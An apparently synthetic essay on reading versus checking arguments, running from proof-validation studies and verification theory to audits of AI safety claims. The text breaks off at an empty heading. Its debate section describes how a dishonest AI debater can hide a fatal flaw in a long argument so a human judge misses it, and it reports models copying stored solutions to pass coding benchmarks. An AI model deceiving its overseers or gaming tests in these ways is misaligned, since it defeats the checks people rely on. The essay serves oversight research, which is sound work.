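# Reading an Explanation and Checking It: The Difference, and Why It Matters for Auditing Claims about AI Systems

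## What reading, checking and reproducing each involve

Reading a text means following it well enough to restate it. Checking it means testing each step, and whether the steps support the author's claim, in a way that would reveal an error. The two can feel similar because both involve going through the lines in order and both can leave a person with a sense of having understood. The difference matters whenever people rely on work they did not do themselves, such as a proof in a journal, a statistical result or a company's report on the safety of an AI system.

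A theorem of elementary arithmetic is enough to show the difference between reading an explanation and checking it. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, analysed four students' attempts to prove that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. The attempt they call "The Gap" runs, in outline, as follows. Let n be an integer with n² = 3x, where x is an integer. Then 3 divides n². Since n² = 3x, n·n = 3x. Thus 3 divides n.

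It reads smoothly. Every symbol has a meaning, and no sentence is false, because the theorem is true and the last sentence only states its conclusion. But nothing supports the word "thus". The sentences before it give one fact, that n² is a multiple of 3, in three notations. To fill the gap, as Selden and Selden remark, would amount to proving the theorem. (Of the eight undergraduates to whom they showed it, four saw at first that it was no proof, and six by the end of the interview.)

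One way to expose the hole is to replace 3 with 4 in the argument: n² = 4x, so n·n = 4x, thus 4 divides n. This reads just as smoothly, but it is wrong, since 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. The theorem must depend on a property of 3 that 4 lacks, and The Gap uses no such property.

A valid proof does. Every positive integer has the form 3k, 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, where k is zero or a positive integer. Suppose n is not a multiple of 3. Then there are two cases:

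- If n = 3k + 1, then n² = 9k² + 6k + 1 = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1.
- If n = 3k + 2, then n² = 9k² + 12k + 4 = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1.

Either way, n² is one more than a multiple of 3, so it is not a multiple of 3. Hence n² can be a multiple of 3 only if n is. The same method fails for 4, as it should, because n = 4k + 2 gives n² = 4(4k² + 4k + 1), which is a multiple of 4 although n is not.

### Passing over a line and assenting to it

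Selden and Selden distinguish reading from checking at the level of the single sentence. Take the statement that 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 is not a multiple of 3. A person can say it in inner speech and move on, or they can assent to it, which means consciously agreeing on the basis of something they know, in this case that only every third integer is a multiple of 3. Assent may take a moment, and the inference behind it may happen outside awareness. Still, someone who only reads the line has made a mistake as a checker, even if the line is correct and they believe it, because they have not tested it.

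*Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought*, an earlier column by Selden and Selden (2000), describes what mathematicians do when they check a whole proof. They ask questions about the text, recall the definitions and theorems it depends on, and sometimes construct a small proof of their own to get from one line to the next. Some are not satisfied until they have gone through the whole proof again in one unbroken train of thought. Selden and Selden conjecture that they do this because certain errors are not located in any single part. A check written out in full is often much longer than the proof. But almost all of it is done silently, so a colleague who reports having "gone through" a proof may have done any amount of this checking or none.

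The proof by cases also shows how easy it is to miss a small error. The student's original version, which Selden and Selden accept as a proof, requires k to be positive. The forms 3k, 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 therefore begin at 3, and the proof leaves out 1 and 2. Allowing k to be zero fixes this, and no mathematician would reject the proof over it. But Selden and Selden repeat the condition in their own commentary, which they wrote to examine every line.

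### From reading to replication

Several distinct activities lie between a first reading and a full replication, and each can reveal errors that remain after the ones before it.

1. *Reading.* The person follows the text. This turns up misprints, undefined terms and open contradictions. The Gap has none.
2. *Restating.* The person puts the claim in their own words and works out what a proof of it would have to show. "A positive integer is a multiple of 3 whenever its square is" expresses the same theorem, and whoever turns it into "if n² is, then n is" knows that a direct proof must start from n² and arrive at n. Vague claims come to light here, and so do the reader's own misunderstandings.
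3. *Checking locally.* Does each step follow from what precedes it? The Gap fails at this point. So does a line in another of the students' arguments, where 9n² + 6n + 1 turns into 3n(n + 2) + 1. Someone who tests only a chosen or random part of the steps is making a spot check, and has to infer the state of the rest.
4. *Checking against the claim.* Do the steps prove this claim, or a different one? An argument that Selden and Selden call "The Converse" starts from the right assumption, then sets n = 3m for no stated reason and computes n² = 3(3m²). The algebra is correct. What it shows is that the square of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 3, which is the theorem backwards.
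5. *Reproduction.* Someone gets the same result again from the original data, code or model. If they cannot, there may be a bug, a miscopied figure or a step that the authors left out of their description. Flaws in the data themselves survive, because the rerun inherits them.
6. *Replication.* Someone gets a consistent result from new data or from an independently built version. This can expose a result that was due to chance or to a peculiarity of the first dataset. A failed replication does not show which part of the original went wrong.

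The first four rungs are nearly enough to check a theorem, because a written proof contains its own evidence, unlike a report of an experiment or of a measurement of an AI system. Completing a higher rung also doesn't mean that someone has completed the lower ones. For example, a person can rerun a script and get the published number to the last digit without knowing whether the script computes what the paper describes.

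The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguished reproducing from replicating by whether new data are used, as the list above does, and warned that some fields use the two terms in the opposite senses. Computer science was one of them. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results another team has confirmed, announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) that it was swapping its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences. A replication badge from before mid-May 2020 therefore means what a reproduction badge means now.

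Machines can take over the third rung. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the program's core, called the kernel, has only the minimum machinery needed to construct statements in that language and check them. A person or another program first has to formalize the theorem and its proof, which means translating them into the language. The kernel cannot check whether the translated statement still means what the original did. That property, called statement fidelity, belongs to the fourth rung.

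The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the two questions and gives its own series of increasingly strict checks for the first. Lean has a keyword for The Gap, "sorry", which an author can write where a proof is missing. The editor still shows tick marks beside a theorem that depends on another theorem containing "sorry", so the manual's second check is to list every assumption on which the result rests. A further check replays the stored proof through the kernel. The stored proof is an example of a certificate, which is extra material supplied with an answer to make it easy to check.

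### Two uses of "faithful"

The documentation of Axiom Math's *verify proof*, a tool for checking Lean proofs, gives an example of a valid proof that the tool rejects. The stated claim was 2 = 2, but the submitted proof established 1 = 1, so the statements did not match. A faithful check tests the claim as stated. Someone who checked only whether the proof was valid would have accepted it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation of a model's output plausible when it convinces people and faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached the output. Suppose someone asks a model whether 141 is a multiple of 3, and it answers yes, because the digits add up to 6. The arithmetic is correct, but checking it doesn't show whether the model added the digits or had seen the answer in its training data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language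 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe the model's process directly and have to work with proxies.

### The same ladder for a claim about an AI system

Suppose a developer publishes a report with the sentence "the model scores 80% on this test and is safe to release". It is as easy to read as The Gap, but even restating it is difficult, because the meaning of the score depends on what the test measures. A high score is good news if the test measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, but a reason to hold the model back if it measures knowledge useful for building weapons. The sentence also contains two claims, a measurement and a judgement, connected only by "and".

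| What a reader of the report sees | What a checker would need | What the checker could find |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the test | The test items and their reference answers | Faulty items; items that were in the training data |
| "80%" | The model's full outputs | Copied answers; refusals that look like inability |
| A sentence on scoring | The scoring code or rubric | Wrong answers with full marks, or right ones with none |
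| The model's name | Access to the same version, with the same settings | A figure that does not come back in a rerun |
| One result | A log of every run, including discarded ones | A lucky run out of many |
| "Safe to release" | The threshold, and the reasoning from score to decision | Evidence for some other claim |

Published reports seldom supply the information described in the middle column. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or enough to tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) under which developers would disclose what their tests of chemical and biological capabilities measure, how they ran them and how the results bear on decisions. *What do model reports say about their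 ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared that standard with three reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, but examples of test material and full lists of test conditions were among the weaker points in all three.

The situation is much the same beyond safety tests. Evaluation Cards, a public collection of reported benchmark results, finds that 78% of them omit at least one relevant detail of the set-up, so nobody can independently rerun them. The details requested from developers are mundane, such as the permitted length of the output, the number of attempts and the version of the software that ran the test.

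OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro shows what a checker can find with the materials in hand. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks drawn from existing software projects, and a model passes a task when its code passes a set of tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, using AI agents for one review and five software engineers per suspect task for another. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct code because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others passed incomplete fixes.

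If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, then at least 10% of the tasks are both broken and passed, which is about one pass in eight. Some of those passes may be good solutions, but you can't tell which from the score. Reproducing the result would not have exposed the problem, because anyone who ran the same tasks against the same tests should have got roughly 80% again. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Reading the tasks would not have been enough to discover this copying, because a checker also needs a record of what the model did.

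Other errors can be found only at the sixth rung. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped using the benchmark because of growing contamination, meaning that test material had entered models' training data. Testing on new, comparable items can reveal an inflated score that rerunning the old items would only repeat.

A person who reproduces the 80% has checked the measurement but not the second half of the sentence, "safe to release". To check that, they would need the developer's reasoning, and possibly a different model. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor may need, among other materials, a version of the model with minimal safeguards, since a model that declines to answer questions about pathogens can appear to lack knowledge of them.

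An outsider who obtains such materials can conduct an audit, which is an examination of a claim by someone other than its author, with defined access and a reported finding. For the most capable AI systems, Brundage and colleagues ask for more than this. They call for rigorous verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of developers' practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. What an auditor can do depends on their access. With only the published report, they can restate the claim and look for inconsistencies, but to reproduce the 80% they need the items, the scoring code and the model.

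## The theory of when checking costs less than producing

An auditor who has the items, the scoring code and the model still has to check the claim. This may take almost no time, as long as the developer's own work took, or far longer, depending mainly on the form of the claim.

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by giving two factors:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

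Cole is said to have spent three years of Sundays searching for the factors. Checking them takes one multiplication, and the person doing it doesn't need to trust Cole or know how he found them.

### Answers with cheap checks

Cole's factors are what computer scientists call a certificate, which is evidence that lets a computer check an answer. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" is in NP because the factor itself is the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether computers can also answer all such questions in polynomial time. Most experts think they can't, but nobody has proved it. Cook gives a larger version of Cole's example in *Asymmetric generation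 / verification costs*. Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while confirming a proposed pair takes a split second.

Primality seems harder to certify, because the claim is that no factor exists. Vaughan Pratt found a way in 1975. To certify that 31 is prime, the producer supplies the number 3 and the prime factors of 30, which are 2, 3 and 5. The checker divides powers of 3 by 31 and finds that 3^30 leaves a remainder of 1, while 3^15, 3^10 and 3^6 leave 30, 25 and 16. No power before the 30th can therefore leave 1, so the first 30 powers leave 30 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with 31. If 31 were composite, some of the numbers from 1 to 30 would share a factor with it, leaving fewer than 30 possible remainders. For a large prime p, the prime factors of p − 1 need certificates of their own, but the full certificate stays short.

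Some answers are cheap to check with no extra material at all. Suppose someone multiplies two tables of numbers (matrices) A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that the product is C. Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed this test in the 1970s:

1. Pick a list r of n numbers, each 0 or 1, by tossing a coin for each.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare.

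If C is right, the two results always agree. If C has a single wrong entry, they differ whenever the coin flip multiplied by that entry is 1, which is half the time. Several errors in one row can cancel out, but at most half the time. With all the other flips fixed, the two possible values of a flip multiplied by an error give different totals for the discrepancy in that row, and at most one of those totals is zero. So each trial misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

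For n = 1000, the schoolbook method of multiplying A by B takes a billion multiplications. A trial takes at most three million, a million for each product of a matrix and a list, so 20 trials take 60 million. The check is about 17 times cheaper than the work, and for n = 10,000 it is about 170 times cheaper. (Faster ways of multiplying matrices narrow the gap.)

Recomputing random entries of C would be a much worse test. If one of the million entries is wrong, a checker has to recompute half a million of them for an even chance of finding it, which takes 500 million multiplications. One of Freivalds' trials gives the same chance with three million, because every entry of C goes into the comparison. But the checker has to toss the coins after the producer has committed to C, because someone who knows r in advance can choose errors that cancel.

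### Claims about every case

One pair of factors proves that a number is composite. Proving that a program never deletes the wrong file is harder, because the claim covers everything the program might do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Cook makes the milder point that, for problems in general, it is usually harder to certify that there is no solution, because it is hard to know whether you have looked hard enough. Some problems do have a certificate that no solution exists. For example, the equations x + y = 1 and 2x + 2y = 3 have no common solution, because doubling the first and subtracting it from the second gives 0 = 1.

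Nobody has a certificate of that kind for the claim that a large AI model behaves well on all inputs, though researchers have proved some such claims about small neural networks. Testing every input is impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words. Auditors therefore have to test a sample and draw a weaker conclusion about how often the model fails.

Even the weaker conclusion takes many trials to establish if failures are rare. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs enough trials that a model with p = 1/10,000 would pass them all with probability at most 5%. That takes 29,956 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total. A model that only just meets this standard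 would still fail about 100 times a day if it received a million requests a day. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in actual use, so it is little help in estimating how often the model would fail for a user who is looking for inputs that make it fail.

Spot checks of an argument have a similar weakness. If one of 1,000 steps is false and a checker tests 50 at random, they have a 95% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, they would have to test 950 steps. With ten false steps, 50 checks miss them all about 60% of the time, and with 100, less than 0.5% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good for estimating how common errors are in a body of data, where a few do little harm, but poor for checking a proof, which one false step can ruin.

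### How a producer can make errors easy to find

Checking can take much less work if the producer has to answer questions. For example, a producer might have two networks, each with 50 numbered points and lines between some of them, and claim that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. There are about 3 × 10^64 renumberings to rule out. The checker secretly picks one of the networks by tossing a coin, shuffles its numbers, and asks the producer which network it was. If the claim is true, a producer with enough computing power can always tell. If the claim is false, the shuffled network could equally well have come from either, so the producer can only guess. After 20 correct answers in a row, the checker can dismiss luck, because a guessing producer would have less than a one in a million chance of getting them all right.

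This is an interactive proof. A theorem from around 1990, written IP = PSPACE, shows that a fast checker who can question an untrusted producer can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solving takes. The checker can therefore verify many claims that a problem has no solution. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) cites the theorem as evidence of how much interaction with a prover can help.

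Probabilistically checkable proofs don't need the conversation. The producer writes the proof in a redundant form, usually using polynomials, that spreads any error over nearly the whole text. Suppose a proof consists of 1,000 numbers. Working modulo the prime 1,000,003, the producer finds the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through all of them and lists its values at 1,000,003 points. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 999 points. Changing even one of the original numbers therefore changes more than 99.9% of the list, so an entry picked at random will almost certainly be different.

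The checker has no correct list to compare with, so the full construction must also test that the list comes from such a polynomial and that the steps of the proof follow from one another. The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, shows that this is possible for any claim in NP. The producer can write the certificate in a form that lets a checker catch a false claim at least half the time by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is.

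So the limit on spot checks applies to proofs in their ordinary form, and the producer can remove it with extra work. But the producer has to start from a certificate that a machine can check. An English paragraph on why a model is safe is not such a certificate, and translating it into formal language brings back the problem of statement fidelity.

### Is checking easier in general?

People who work on AI safety often say that verification is easier than generation. If that's true, people can give difficult work to AI systems they don't fully trust and check the results. The obvious objection is that this claim generalizes from NP, which by definition contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Saying that checking is probably easier than finding for those problems is a much weaker claim.

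Checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that stops, but Turing proved that no method can always work out whether an arbitrary program stops. A more practical example is the product of two large primes. It takes seconds to make one, but someone who receives only the product may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

One reply is that the checker needn't accept arbitrary programs. If a program arrives and it isn't clear that it stops, the checker can send it back and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof. In the case of the primes, the producer can just hand over the factors. What made the checking hard was that the producer kept back something they knew. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes—

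but it has a price, because a checker who rejects whatever they cannot check also throws away sound work. For some claims, such as good behaviour on all inputs, they might have to reject everything.

The slogan's defenders also argue that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Sceptics answer that this work is easy only because nobody expects reviewers and investigators to catch everything. In software security, for example, it is very hard to establish that a program has no holes, because the defender has to look everywhere and an attacker needs only one. But once someone points to a hole, confirming it is usually easy, and if their explanation is hard to follow, they can demonstrate the hole by breaking in. Paul Christiano, who has researched ways for people to supervise AI systems,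 considers this asymmetry important because a second AI system could point out the holes.

That helps only if the second system finds the flaws that exist. It may stop reporting problems because none are left or because it has missed some. Sceptics add that the lack of known examples of undetectable flaws is weak evidence that they are rare, because people would mostly fail to notice them. One can at least count the flaws that took an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to find, and see how quickly the numbers fall. A flaw that everyone knows is there but nobody can locate is a harder case.

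### Obfuscated arguments

In AI safety research, a debate is an exchange in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, who rules only on a narrow point at the end. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate about a large software change. The critic says a function returns the wrong value, the author defends the function, and they narrow the disagreement until it depends on which version of a library is in use. The judge can look that up without reading the code.

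*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. To do this, the debater picks a subclaim related to the answer they have to defend, one that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. Neither the debater nor their opponent knows which steps are false.

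Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite but whose factors nobody has published. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can run a test that shows the number is composite, so they know that at least one of the two claims is false, but they would have to factor the number to say reliably which. Mathematicians were in this position with 2^67 − 1 for 27 years. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was composite, using a method that gives no factors, and nobody knew the factors until Cole found them.

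Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing for primality. The physics arguments worried them more, because they saw no feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments from the honest ones. Both kinds were long and depended on many steps, and almost any step the judge examined would be correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if it is small enough for random checking to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws. This is the same calculation as for spot checks, and a motivated opponent has not improved the odds of finding a flaw.

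Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if its label was correct.

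Suppose a dishonest prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither side can tell which it is. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whatever the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by ten percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick one level down, the estimator is off by about one point, so the prover gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always hold a dishonest prover to small average gains, with computing effort not too far above the prover's. But the effort grows very steeply with the number of subclaims at each level. Their bound contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q = 10, so q has to stay small.

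Under this protocol, an honest prover with a correct argument can be sure of winning only if the argument is also stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have a small effect on the conclusion. The paper measures stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. The protocol takes less work than a full check only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, so it works well for arguments from accumulated evidence and badly for mathematical proofs, where everything depends on every step.

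An earlier version of the paper shows how such a step can fail. Its main theorem was wrong because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed marginal ones. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the current version dates from July 2026.

### Checking a trained model

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked whether checking a simple trained classifier takes fewer labelled examples than training one. If the claim is only that the classifier is wrong at most 15% of the time, the checker can test it on a modest random sample, whose size doesn't depend on how complicated the classifier is.

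A buyer may also want to know whether another classifier of the same type could do much better than 15% on this data. The claim that none could is a claim that no solution exists, and it needs a certificate. Goldwasser and colleagues found one for the simplest class, in which each classifier outputs "no" below some cut-off and "yes" above it. The producer points to a group of examples labelled "yes" at the low end and a group labelled "no" further up, each making up 10% of the data. Any cut-off low enough to get some of the first group right gets all of the second group wrong, so every classifier of this type errs at least 10% of the time. The checker only has to confirm the sizes of the two groups.

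Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to classifiers made of d such cut-offs. Learning one takes on the order of d examples, while checking one takes about √d. For d = 10,000, that is 10,000 examples to learn and 100 to check, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. However, the accepted classifier may have about twice the error of the best one. They also constructed a class for which checking that a classifier is close to the best takes about as many examples as learning does. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, later proved a general lower bound for checking of order √d/ε² examples, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best classifier, so the square-root saving is about the largest possible. These results concern well-understood mathematical classes and don't carry over directly to large language models.

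A method closer to an actual audit starts from a more limited claim, such as "the model gives a harmful answer to 2% of these requests". *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the model's owner can do most of the evaluation without the auditor having to trust them. In the simplest protocol, the auditor chooses a random set of test inputs and the owner reports a result for each. The auditor confirms that the results add up to the claimed rate, then spot-checks a few by re-evaluating them. To shift the rate by one percentage point, a dishonest owner has to misreport at least 1% of the results, and a spot check of 300 finds a false report with a probability of about 95%. If g is the smallest discrepancy that matters, the owner evaluates on the order of 1/g² inputs and the auditor on the order of 1/g. For a discrepancy of one percentage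 point, that is on the order of 10,000 inputs for the owner and 100 for the auditor.

This spot check works, unlike the one on the 1,000-step argument, because a false claim about a rate requires many false reports. It is less useful for rare failures, because detecting a discrepancy of 1 in 10,000 still takes on the order of 10,000 evaluations.

In practice, an auditor who uses inputs from real users has to collect about 1/g² of them, even though they evaluate only a few. Artificial inputs avoid this, because the owner and the auditor can generate the same ones from a public random number, such as a lottery result drawn after the owner has fixed the model. Any number of auditors can also reuse the owner's work. But the certificate then covers artificial inputs, which may differ from what users send. And if the owner's human raters disagree completely with the auditor's on 2% of the answers,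 Couteau and colleagues' protocol works only for discrepancies above four percentage points.

### Claims produced and claims checked

Even when each check is cheaper than the work it checks, a community can fall behind. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, compare two rates:

- claims produced per year = budget ÷ cost per claim
- claims checked per year = available expert hours ÷ hours per check

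Kallel and El Louadi's example is ten mathematical results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with proofs in Lean. OpenAI put the computing cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Lean checks the proofs, but people still have to read the statements, which are a tiny fraction of the code. One of those statements is 223 lines long, and Kallel and El Louadi estimate that a specialist who can also read Lean would need days to check whether it matches the original conjecture.

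At $2,000 per claim, an annual budget of $1 million pays for 500 claims. Suppose a check takes 24 hours and five specialists in the field can each spare 100 hours a year. Together they can check about 20 claims. OpenAI did not say how many problems it attempted without success, so 500 may be too high, but it would have to be too high by a factor of 24 for the specialists to check every claim.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that mechanical checking removed an overlooked benefit of checking by hand. A mathematician who went through a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and so tended to notice if the statement was wrong. Now somebody has to check the statement separately, without the reward of learning a new technique. Kallel and El Louadi rely on two cases from one company, and they assume that the supply of experts is fixed for some years. The hours each check takes are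 easier to change than that supply. They recommend, for example, that formal statements use definitions from the shared library wherever possible, because other people have already examined those.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) attributes much of the work of checking research written in ordinary prose to the form of the paper. An author has in mind a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, but writes it out in sequence, reducing many of the connections to a "thus" or a "moreover" and omitting some assumptions. Each reader who wants to check the paper has to rebuild the network first, so readers repeat the same work. If an AI system wrote the text, there may never have been a network to rebuild.

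Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a diagram in which claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions are separate items joined by labelled arrows such as "supports" and "contradicts". A reviewer can examine one claim and only what supports it, while someone else examines another. Software can flag a claim that its author has marked as supported but that has no arrow leading to it.

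A blueprint of The Gap, the failed proof about multiples of 3, would pass that test. Its author would draw an arrow from "n·n = 3x" to "3 divides n", and a person would still have to notice that this step is the theorem itself and that the author gives no reason for it. The arrow would at least show them where to look. Ma accepts that people can fabricate plausible blueprints as well as plausible prose, and describes the expected saving as a hypothesis that needs testing. If blueprints did halve the time per check, the five specialists would check about 40 of the 500 claims that arrive each year, instead of 20.

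## Studies of people who look for errors by reading

Calculations of how much effort a check takes usually assume that the checker will find any error. Researchers in mathematics education have tested this assumption by giving people short arguments, some sound and some not, and asking which are proofs. Proofs suit such experiments because the reader needs little beyond the text and the researcher usually knows the right answer.

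### Eight students and four arguments

Selden and Selden also used the four student-written arguments they analysed, among them The Gap and The Converse, in an experiment. They showed the arguments to eight undergraduates at an American state university, an entire class that had been learning to write proofs for about a month. Each student spent about an hour with an interviewer, who also taught the course. The students first tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded. They then read the arguments one at a time, thinking aloud, and said whether each was a proof. Finally, they went through all four again and could change their minds. They could answer "unsure" until the end of that second round.

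Besides The Gap, The Converse and the valid proof by cases, Selden and Selden used an argument they call "Errors Galore". It treats odd and even numbers separately, though that distinction has no obvious bearing on multiples of 3. It also writes an odd number as 3n + 1 and uses n for two different numbers in the same equation.

Eight students each judged four arguments, giving 32 verdicts. At first, 15 verdicts were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". The number of right verdicts rose to 18 by the end of the first reading and to 26 (81%) by the end of the second.

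Selden and Selden conclude that the students began no better than chance, and later papers repeat this. That is a little harsh, because they counted every "unsure" as a failure. Of the 23 definite first verdicts, 15 (65%) were right. The final score of 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the four arguments were flawed, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 75%. Better evidence of progress is that all eight students ended up accepting the valid proof, while rejections of the flawed arguments rose from 10 out of 24 to 18.

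Most of the errors the students noticed were local. Five students objected to equations such as n² = 9n², and four to the faulty way of writing odd numbers. Several spent a long time on a line of Errors Galore that contains four mistakes, although the next sentence doesn't depend on it and only repeats the starting assumption. One student worked on that argument for 15 minutes and then accepted it, apart from what he took to be a minor slip in notation.

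The Converse, in which the algebra is correct but the proof runs in the wrong direction, misled students the most. Only two students rejected it at first, and four accepted it. One who accepted it wrote that it was the easiest of the four proofs to understand. Only two students correctly said that it proved the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves. This fits the idea that redoing the work is a good way to check it, but these two may simply have been the strongest students. One of the two also misread Errors Galore, apparently because it reminded her of her own false start.

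The interviewer didn't teach the students how to check a proof or tell them whether an argument was one. But the interviewer did ask questions, and it's hard to separate their effect from the effect of a second look. A student whom Selden and Selden call KC read The Converse aloud and thought it was a proof. After some discussion of its wording, she sat in silence for 30 seconds and changed her mind because the last line has m where it should have n, which is a slip. The real fault is that the argument sets n = 3m without justification. She found it only after the interviewer asked where m had come from, a prompt that an auditor working alone would not get.

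### Mathematicians on the same arguments

Selden and Selden assumed, without testing it, that mathematicians would agree on such short texts. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber gave the same four arguments to eight mathematicians at a regional American university, all active researchers with refereeing experience. They thought aloud, and six finished all four in under ten minutes. Weber then gave them up to 45 minutes for four harder arguments, presented as journal submissions.

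A few years later Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, compared 12 mathematicians with 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England. Each participant read alone from a screen with hidden cameras that recorded their eye movements. They read the same four arguments, plus one from calculus and one that Weber had written with a deliberate error.

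Weber's planted error is a good test of checking, because the argument around it is sound. It claims to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes. Multiply them all together, add 4, and call the result a.
2. Then a leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.
3. Every number that leaves a remainder of 1 is divisible by a prime that also leaves a remainder of 1.
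4. But none of the listed primes divides a, because it would then have to divide 4. This is a contradiction.

The third step is false, because 9 leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. This case can arise in the proof, since a would be 9 if the list contained only the prime 5. The false step is easy to believe because the theorem is true and a similar argument works for primes that leave a remainder of 3.

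The table gives the number of people who accepted each argument.

| Argument | Selden and Selden: 8 students, first verdict | The same 8 students, final verdict | Inglis and Alcock: 18 students | Inglis and Alcock: 12 mathematicians | Weber: 8 mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors Galore | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The Converse | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted error | – | – | 8 | 0 | 0 |
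| Valid proof by cases | 5 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| The Gap | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Calculus argument | – | – | 11 | 6 | – |

The first three rows contain the arguments with clear mistakes. The mathematicians gave 60 verdicts on them across the two studies and rejected them every time. The Loughborough students accepted them in 28 of 54 verdicts. So experts can check an argument effectively by reading it, at least when it is a page or less and the mistake is clear.

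Going by the times Inglis and Alcock report, the mathematicians spent an average of only about two minutes on each argument. The students took about as long, so extra time does not explain why the mathematicians found more errors.

Readers can reach the right verdict without a successful check, so counting verdicts can overstate how many checks succeeded. Weber recalls an earlier study he did with Alcock, in which 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of the six had a legitimate mathematical reason.

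### Where the experts looked

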